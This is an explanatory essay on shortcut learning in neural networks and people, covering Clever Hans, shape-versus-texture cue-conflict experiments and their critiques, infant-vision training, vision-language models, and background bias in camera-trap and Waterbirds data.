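# Shortcut learning in neural networks and the shortcuts people take

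## What a shortcut is and what it can save

Shortcut learning occurs when a system that learns from examples solves a task with a cue its designers did not have in mind. The cue works on data like the training data, but the system fails when the cue no longer predicts the right answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned where stars appear but nothing usable about what they look like.

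Position and shape both gave the right label for every training picture, so no learner could work out from those pictures alone which one the designers meant. People typically sort the pictures by shape, so position looks like the wrong answer to them, but they bring that expectation to the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer.

### Where shortcuts sit among decision rules

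A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an answer, and Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by the tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training data. In a task of telling stars from moons, for example, answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel fails because moons contain white pixels too. Other rules, such as memorising the training pictures, fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Researchers usually detect this problem, called overfitting, by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. Shortcuts and the intended solution both pass this test, but only the intended solution also passes an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

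An out-of-distribution test reveals a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut relies on. The moons in the toy pictures are smaller than the stars, so a network could also have sorted them by counting white pixels. That rule would still work if the shapes were moved, and only a test with varied sizes would reveal it. A good score on one out-of-distribution test is therefore weaker evidence that the network learned the intended solution than it looks.

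Which shortcut a system learns depends on the system as well as the data. The star and moon network was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the picture, so it could easily learn to use position. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from learning the position rule.

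This definition is informal. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that researchers still have no agreed formal one, and it requires a shortcut to be easy to learn. It seems better to leave ease out of the definition, because a rule could pass the usual test and fail the changed one without being especially easy to learn. How often a feature gives the right label (its predictivity) is separate from how easily a learner can extract it (its availability). The core feature is the one the designer meant the learner to use, here shape.

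### Rats, students and a horse

Experimenters ran into the same problem with animals long before they had neural networks to test. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay in The Gradient by members of the same group, describes rats at the University of Oxford that found their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the researchers controlled for odour. The story is an anecdote from a conversation in the early 1990s between one of the group and a colleague, Nicholas Rawlins, who confirmed it by email in 2019.

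Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning in people with two invented students. Alice has spent weeks immersed in Hannibal's wars, while Bob memorized the chapter the night before the exam. The exam includes a question on whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants, and Bob does better. Education researchers call Bob's approach surface learning. It helps on typical multiple-choice exams but tends to fail on essay questions, so switching to essays can expose it, much as an out-of-distribution test can expose a network's shortcut.

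Clever Hans is far better documented. Hans was a horse in Berlin who tapped out answers to sums, dates and questions about music with his hoof, even for strangers when his owner, a Mr. von Osten, was away. A commission looked for trickery in September 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which earlier demonstrations had mostly not done, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans tapped the number shown on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. In another test, two men each whispered a number into his ear, so that only Hans could know the sum, and he got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated the problems and knew the sums themselves, he got 29 of 31 right.

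To find the cue, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. He was responding to small movements that questioners made without knowing it. They leaned slightly forward after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when the count reached the right number, which ended it. Once Pfungst knew these signs, he could make Hans give any answer he chose by making them on purpose, and could make him fail by holding them back.

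Testing Hans with strangers while von Osten was away did not remove the cue, because every stranger who knew the answer gave it too. The test looked severe, though, and Hans's correct answers won over at least one sceptic. Geirhos and colleagues draw the general lesson that good performance on a dataset does not establish the ability the dataset was supposed to measure. They adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for the study of animals: an observer should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well. Their argument does not rule out that networks can have such abilities.

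### What it costs to learn a rule and what it costs to use one

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out random. During training a program feeds the network labelled examples, and a loss function measures how far each output lies from its label. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy. On a single example it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Gradient descent works out which change in each weight would lower the loss and moves all the weights a small step in that direction:

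$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The program repeats this step over many examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network applies the same arithmetic to every input.

This partly explains why shortcuts survive training. If position alone has brought $p$ up to 0.99 on nearly every picture, little loss remains to push the weights towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor.

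The effort in this story goes into learning a rule, which takes examples, training steps or practice. Using a rule also takes effort every time, in computation for a machine and in time, attention and working memory for a person.

Once trained, a standard image network does the same amount of computation whichever feature determines its answer. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls such networks static because their sequence of operations and their weights do not change from one input to the next. Classifying a photograph of a cat takes the same number of multiplications whether the network relies on the fur or the outline, so any saving from a shortcut comes during training.

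People seem to work differently. Primate brains can spend more time and energy on images that are harder to recognise, and Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) imitated this in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*. They used a recurrent network, in which signals also circulate within a layer, and ran it on each image until its answer reached a set level of confidence. At one such level, it finished quickly on about half the images and ran longer on the hard ones. Its running times predicted how long people took on the same images better than did several feedforward networks, in which signals pass through once from input to output. This is direct evidence about hard and easy images, but not about hard and easy features. It is plausible that in many tasks a person needs more effort to judge by one feature than by another, but this has to be shown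 for each task.

A shortcut can save an image network some learning, while it can save a person both learning and effort each time they use it. If this is right, people should rely on shortcuts more when they are hurried and less when they have time, whereas a trained image network will keep applying the same rule until somebody retrains it. This is only a hypothesis. Comparisons of people and networks in vision, medicine and reasoning test it, and the results may differ between these areas.

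There are also exceptions among neural networks. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) covers image networks that vary their computation with the input. Some stop at an early layer when they can, some send different inputs down different paths, and some drop parts of the image along the way. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can also use more computation on one question than on another. Even a static network, which always uses the same amount of computation, cannot compute every feature, because some features need more steps than its fixed number of layers allows.

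### Why a shortcut can be a good choice

Herbert Simon introduced economics to the idea that thinking takes time and effort in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists of the time assumed an "economic man" who knows all the options and can calculate which is best. Simon wanted to replace this assumption with a model of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, an approach he soon named bounded rationality. For instance, someone selling a house may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. The seller can set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer above it. Simon also tried the approach on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but by looking only for a clearly won position, he could limit his search to fewer than 100.

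Psychologists call such procedures heuristics. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define them as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or not, that ignore part of the information. A heuristic is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense only if it fails somewhere the designer wanted it to work, which happens when the ignored information starts to matter.

Neither word implies that the method is a bad one. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, pointed out that standard theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A cheaper, less accurate method would then be more sensible. In the research Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier review, ignoring some information sometimes made judgments more accurate than weighing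 all of it, for instance when samples were small or outcomes were hard to predict. Whether a shortcut is worth taking depends on what it saves, how often conditions change, and how much harm an error does when they change.

### Finding out which cue an observer follows

In ordinary pictures the cues agree. A cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the observer used. In a cue conflict, the cues point to different answers. If a star appears where the moons used to be, an observer who goes by shape will answer "star", while one who goes by position will answer "moon". An observer who goes by position will score about 50% if positions are random, which looks like guessing, but close to zero if the stars and moons have swapped places, which is far below what guessing would produce.

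The best-known version pits shape against texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and an earlier team used a technique called style transfer to give the shape of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images and asked people and convolutional networks (CNNs) for a single category each time. They had first made sure that all four of their networks classified the source pictures correctly. Without this check, an answer of "elephant" might only mean that the network could not recognise that cat in the first place. The score is the shape bias:

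$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. An observer who gives 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 irrelevant ones therefore has the same shape bias, 75%, as one who gives 75 and 25, though the first observer mostly failed to recognise anything.

The method also assumes that shape and texture can be cleanly separated, which is not always true. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) shows images from the standard set in which the shape or the texture is ambiguous. An observer who misses an ambiguous cue may have no preference against it.

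Even a clean conflict between two cues shows only which one a network follows. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, separate this from reliance, meaning how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. A network might follow texture in every conflict and still recognise most normal photographs from shape alone if the texture were removed. To measure reliance, researchers weaken one cue and see how far accuracy falls, as Pfungst did with his blinders. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues for this approach over forced choices between conflicting cues.

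The effects of suppressing texture by blurring and shape by warping can be hard to compare, because one operation may do more damage than the other. Measures of low-level change do not establish which does more. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a picture sideways by five pixels, its scores on standard measures of preserved shape dropped sharply, although anyone could still see what it showed. They therefore used simple image features to put both operations on a common scale of how hard the categories are to tell apart, and compared blurred and warped images at strengths where that difficulty was about equal.

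## Object shape and surface texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and his team showed people and networks the cat with elephant skin and similar pictures. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### The cat with elephant skin

Style transfer, the technique behind the pictures, uses a network that can already recognise objects. A program passes a photograph of a cat through this network and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, which preserves the cat's layout. It also passes a close-up of elephant skin through the network, but from this picture it keeps only how strongly pairs of filters respond together:

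$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. The sum runs over every position, so $G$ records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The program then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout resembles the cat's and its $G$ resembles the skin's. The new picture has a cat's contours and an elephant's wrinkles, which also fill the background. ResNet-50, one of the four networks in the experiment, labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71% probability. Its top label for the combined picture was Indian elephant, at 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three.

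The team started from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cats, bottles and trucks. A bottle has no typical surface, so for its texture they used pictures crowded with bottles. They made five combined pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

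Ten people saw the full set. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by the picture for 200 milliseconds and a patch of visual noise for another 200. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain, which made the comparison fairer to networks that process a picture in a single pass. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told people there was no right or wrong answer.

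People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the same test on their own ResNet-50 and published the full counts. The network's answer matched the shape on 11.7% of the pictures and the texture on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. It gave some third category on the remaining 40% or so.

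Geirhos and his team also tried pictures with only one cue. People recognised 87% of line drawings made from the object photographs, while the networks recognised between 18% and 40%. The networks had never seen line drawings in training and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so their low scores are not strong evidence that they were bad with shape. The team therefore relied mainly on the conflict pictures, which look more like photographs.

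In a control experiment, the team told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. Their median response time was 942 milliseconds, against 828 under the neutral instructions. Texture does not seem to be slow to recognise on its own, because people who saw only textures took 769 milliseconds, about the same as people who saw ordinary photographs of objects. Recognising it seems to become slower when there is also a conflicting shape. Different people took part in each version, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people find shape easier to use than texture, at least at the centre of gaze, where the pictures appeared. Away from the centre, human vision relies more on texture statistics.

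### Shape in childhood

Psychologists had studied people's preference for shape long before this, mainly in children learning words. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name and asked which other objects had the same name. The children tended to pick objects of the same shape over objects of the same size or texture.

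Children in this task are working out what a new word covers, which is a different problem from recognising a cat with the wrong skin, but they favour shape in both. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with people of different ages on the pictures whose shape and texture conflict. The youngest group, aged four to six, gave shape answers 88% of the time, against about 96% for adults. Most of the preference is therefore in place before school age, and other studies cited in the paper suggest that it begins at around age two.

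### Why networks learn texture

A network's preference for texture could come from its design or from its training data. One piece of evidence for the data is that networks can do well on ImageNet using only small patches of each photograph. BagNets are restricted to such patches and cannot relate distant parts of a picture to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 33 by 33, it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. Geirhos and his team asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?"

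To test this, they made texture useless by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that a dog might have the brushwork of a landscape. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. It also coped better with most kinds of distortion, though not with blur. Ignoring texture lowered its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs to 82.6%, about ten points below normal. The network trained on ordinary photographs did much worse on the stylized pictures, at 16.4%.

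This shows that a convolutional network can learn to follow shape, but not whether shape is harder to learn than texture. Hermann and colleagues tested that by training networks on conflict pictures, labelled by shape for some networks and by texture for others. Their cleanest test used large letters, standing for shape, built from small copies of another letter, standing for texture. Because both letters came from the same alphabet, neither task was harder in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training time. So shape is not harder for these networks to learn in general. The difficulty depends on what else the training pictures contain and how the training program presents them.

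One cause of the preference for texture was random cropping, a routine step in training. Programs usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A piece of a dog's flank keeps the fur but loses the outline, so across many crops texture predicts the label more reliably than shape does. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then went back to random crops but kept at least 64% of each picture, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, which brought the shape bias to 62.2%.

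The network's answers matched the shape in 38.3% of pictures, up from 11.7%, and the texture in 23.3%, down from 48.4%. Its shape bias therefore rose partly because it improved with shape, although getting worse with texture can raise shape bias on its own. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The training task mattered less than these changes to the pictures. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same photograph, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels on pictures altered in the same way gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage. More recent work does report that the task has an effect. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a marked shift towards shape in image networks trained with language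 guidance, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes generative models, which learn to produce images, as having a much stronger shape bias than traditional convolutional networks.

Hermann and colleagues also found that the later layers of ImageNet-trained networks contain more information about shape than the networks' answers reflect, so a network can learn something about shape and still not use it. Networks trained to prefer shape may also lose that preference when they learn a new task.

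### Training on what an infant sees

Stylized paintings and heavy noise don't resemble what a child sees. Newborns see a blurred, faded world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training pictures, so that a network began with a newborn's view and ended with an adult's.

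For sharpness, the program blurred early pictures heavily and later ones less. For colour, it mixed each picture with a grey copy and gradually reduced the share of grey. Contrast needed more work. A program can break any picture down into waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and fine waves for small details. Infants cannot see faint waves, so the program deleted every wave whose power fell below a threshold:

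$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero, and the network receives the whole picture.

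Lu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the infant training tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and a slightly higher accuracy, 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and one tuned for shape reached 90%, about the level of young children. The team saw a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy across the settings they tried, but the 70% version shows that training can increase shape bias a lot without lowering accuracy.

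The order of the degraded pictures mattered as well as the mixture. Noise and blur had helped in Hermann and colleagues' experiments without any particular order, so Lu and colleagues trained another network on the same mixture of blur, contrast and colour settings but shuffled the ages. The network that saw the ages in order gave more shape answers, and the difference was clear after the first 20 simulated months.

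The team also trained networks on each part of infant vision alone. Earlier research had mostly studied blur, but blur alone raised the shape bias only from 34% to 41%, and blur with colour development raised it to 44%. Contrast alone raised it to 73%, close to the 85% that all three gave together. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that, among the broad waves that survive blurring, the strong ones carry an object's overall structure while the weak ones carry mostly texture, so removing the weak waves removes texture and leaves the structure. Each of these scores comes from a single training run, but the gap between 41% and 73% is large.

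The experiment shows that early limits on vision are enough to steer a network towards shape, probably because there is less texture to learn from early in training. It doesn't establish that infants acquire their shape bias in the same way. Children also move around, handle objects and learn names for them, and the program simplifies infant vision a good deal.

### Doubts about the original test

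All these scores come from the 2019 pictures, and several groups have found problems with them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out three. The elephant's skin includes colour and small pieces of contour as well as texture. It also covers the background, so the texture fills a larger area than the object. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

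Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture outside the object in conflict pictures. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks without retraining. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one that training on stylized pictures produces. So the low scores were partly due to the amount of texture in the pictures.

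Kim et al. asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everybody gives the same answer and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Some of people's 95.9% may therefore reflect how hard the textures were to recognise. This also makes the response times harder to interpret. People who had to answer by texture may have been slow because the shape interfered, or because style transfer had made the texture unclear.

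The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When Kim et al. let ImageNet-trained networks choose among all 1,000 labels, the top answer matched the shape on 4% of the pictures and the texture on 21%. When only the test's categories were allowed, it matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of about 16% with all the labels and 40% with only the test's categories, for the same networks and pictures.

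Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures, with ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture. It scores each cue by $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label among all the network's answers, so a correct label ranked second scores $1/2$. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original pictures and 0.49 on the new test. This is good evidence that ResNet-50 can use both cues when each is clear, but weaker evidence of which one it would follow in a picture of a cat, where both are present.

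### Removing one cue at a time

The experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* used 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and degraded one kind of information at a time. Cutting a photograph into nine squares and shuffling them breaks up the overall shape, and using 36 squares also breaks up smaller shapes such as ears and wheels. A smoothing filter weakens texture but keeps strong edges, and converting to grey removes colour. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words without icons. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that each observer kept.

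| Observer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

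The older ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed, but nearly three quarters when squares of the image were shuffled to break up small shapes. Shuffling preserves the surface pattern within each square, so it should have done little harm if the network relied only on those patterns. The experimenters conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With newer training methods, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy after the finest shuffling, and CLIP came close to people on every measure.

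Comparing different columns gives weaker evidence, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds artificial edges where squares meet. Jiang and colleagues' calibration addresses this problem. Comparing people and networks within the same column is more reliable, because both saw the same damaged pictures. The older ResNet-50 lost more than people did in every column, including the one for texture.

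The two sides also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and his team count a crowd of bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. A network that recognises bottles from small parts could count as texture-biased in their experiment and as reliant on local shape in this one, but under either description it depends on local detail.

People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the photograph was cut into nine pieces and shuffled. When only 16 answers are possible and the photograph is clear, people too can usually identify the object from one part, such as a head or a wheel. A test of whether an observer can use the whole shape therefore needs images whose parts don't give away the answer.

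### Recognising the whole from its parts

Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams, which are sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and another in a different arrangement, such as a wolf and an elephant. An image generator refines the pieces towards both animals at once. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so only the arrangement distinguishes the animals. An observer scores on a pair only by naming both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, a guesser would score on one pair in 81, or 1.2% of the time.

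ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the 72 pairs right. The BagNets got between 1.4% and 5.5%, which indicates that the pieces and the seams between them provide little information about the right answer. Training on stylized pictures, which had greatly raised shape bias, made little or no difference to accuracy on this test. A network can evidently learn to ignore surface texture without learning to combine the parts of an object.

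Some newer networks did far better, and the best approached the human score. Many of these are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and pass information between them using a mechanism called attention. This design alone is not enough for a high score, since one vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got only 23.6% of the pairs right. SigLIP, a transformer of the same type and size that learned from images paired with text, got 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Both do roughly the same amount of computation on each picture, so the difference must come mainly from what they learned.

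To find out how the successful networks do it, Doshi and colleagues blocked attention between distant patches in DINOv2, one layer at a time. DINOv2, a transformer that learned without labels, had got 61.1% of the pairs right. Its score fell sharply when they blocked this attention in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they blocked attention between neighbouring patches instead. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels depended less on distant patches.

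Lu and colleagues found a similar split with 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on stylized pictures in 14.3%, and their infant-trained network in 36.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two chat models that are now old, scored 15.2% and 21.2% despite being instructed to look for a shape.

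Ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are poor at combining the parts of an object into a whole, while people do it well even after a brief look. ImageNet rarely requires this skill, so a network can reach high accuracy without learning it. Given the evidence above, the broader claim that people see shape and networks see texture is too simple. The original pictures exaggerated the contrast, and the older networks use small shapes as well as surfaces.

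### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, have learned from far more varied material than ImageNet, but they still do badly on many pictures that require a viewer to assemble a whole. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on 12 kinds of task, including identifying a word or an animal hidden in a scene and recognising an animal from sparse black and white fragments. The models averaged 18.7% and the best reached 29.7%, while seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the items. The models scored 78.4% on ordinary photographs of animals, so they could recognise the animals when the picture was clear.

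The gap is large, but it reflects more than shape perception. Some tasks also require knowledge, because they use distorted Chinese characters or abstract portraits of particular people. The scoring gives no credit for correctly describing the visible scene, such as the cats in a picture, if the model misses the words they form. Newer models may do better.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) returned to cue conflicts, using cues other than shape and texture. They tested people and open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven kinds of conflict. Three set the left half of a picture against the right, the top against the bottom, and an object in front against one behind it. Another showed three objects, one in each of the red, green and blue channels, and another placed the name of one object over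 a photograph of a different one. The last two mixed the Fourier components of two pictures. Each picture received ten human answers from a pool of more than 54,000 people.

People and models differed most clearly on images that combined the broad waves of one picture with the fine waves of another, such as a blurry truck overlaid with the fine detail of a dog. People chose the object in the broad waves 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. The Gemma models chose the object in the fine waves more often than not. This fits the finding that networks depend more than people on local detail, though it is not the same as a preference for texture, because fine waves also carry sharp outlines.

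The broad waves in such a picture stand out more when it is small or distant. People answering online may have seen the pictures quite small, so their preference for the broad waves might be weaker with larger pictures.

On other conflicts, models either behaved like people or differed from one another. One type of picture combined the wave strengths of one object with the wave positions of another. People followed the positions, which determine where edges fall, 97.4% of the time, and every model did so at least 98.7% of the time. When a written name conflicted with the object, people chose the object 67.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 96.5% for the largest.

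A user can tell a vision-language model, unlike an ordinary image classifier, what to look at. Instructions worked almost perfectly when the choice was between left and right or between text and object. But the best instructions raised the share of answers based on the broad waves only to 67.5% in one InternVL model and 63.1% in one Qwen model. Gavrikov and colleagues then trained a small set of extra inputs that went into the vision part of each model alongside the picture, leaving the model's weights unchanged. With these inputs, the shares rose to 98.8% and 99.3%. The weights could therefore already support answers based on the broad waves, but getting those answers consistently took further training.

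## Scene backgrounds

A photograph shows an object's surroundings as well as its shape and texture. Cows usually stand in pastures, so grass around an animal is some evidence that it is a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

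### Animals at new camera sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Sorting the pictures by hand is slow, so biologists would like to train a classifier at a few sites and use it at many others. Beery and colleagues tested whether this works, using 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They took a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

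The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at familiar sites and 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But each site had its own mix, so a network could improve its accuracy at familiar sites by recognising their rocks and bushes, which wouldn't help at new sites.

Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, so the background may not explain the whole drop. When the team trained and tested on rectangles cut out around the animals, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11, but the error at new sites was still more than double the error at familiar ones. Cropping also removes the need to find the animal in the picture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Researchers still use these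 pictures to test whether classifiers transfer between regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them into other scenes. They sorted the objects into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. In one test set, they gave each object a background from another picture in its own class, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In a second set, the background came from a class chosen at random. Both sets contain rough edges from the cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a mismatched background.

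Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost between 6 and 14 percentage points, while those trained only on the nine classes lost between 13 and 22. The team tried to explain this difference by ImageNet's larger number of photographs and finer categories, but neither accounted for much of it.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, got 40–50% of the answers right, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's class. This figure is a worst case because it comes from searching for the most misleading background for each object. The 6 to 22 points are a better guide to ordinary use.

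More accurate ImageNet networks tended to be better at classifying images from the background alone, but they were also more robust to misleading backgrounds. So a network can get better at using the background without depending on it more.

Training on random backgrounds largely removed the dependence. It raised accuracy on objects in random scenes by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a program that learns from a few hundred examples which parts of a picture belong to the object, then makes such training pictures automatically.

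### How a good average hides a failure

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, controlling how often the background matched the type of bird. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). The task was to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each type had the matching background.

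The table shows the four groups and the accuracy of an imaginary rule that labels every image containing water "waterbird", regardless of the bird.

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

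The average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training pictures:

$$\text{average} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, a_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$, $n$ is their total, 4,795, and $a_g$ is the accuracy on new pictures from that group. The background-only rule gets an average of 95.0%, but it would get 50% if all four groups counted equally.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3%, only 2.3 points better than the background-only rule, and got 60.0% on its worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, the rarest at 1.2% of the data, the network's mistakes there lowered the average by less than half a point, because 40% of 1.2% is about 0.5%. Had it misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would still have been 96.6%.

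The network had classified all of its training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It could evidently fit those 56 without learning a rule that worked for new ones, and once it had, there was almost no loss left to learn from.

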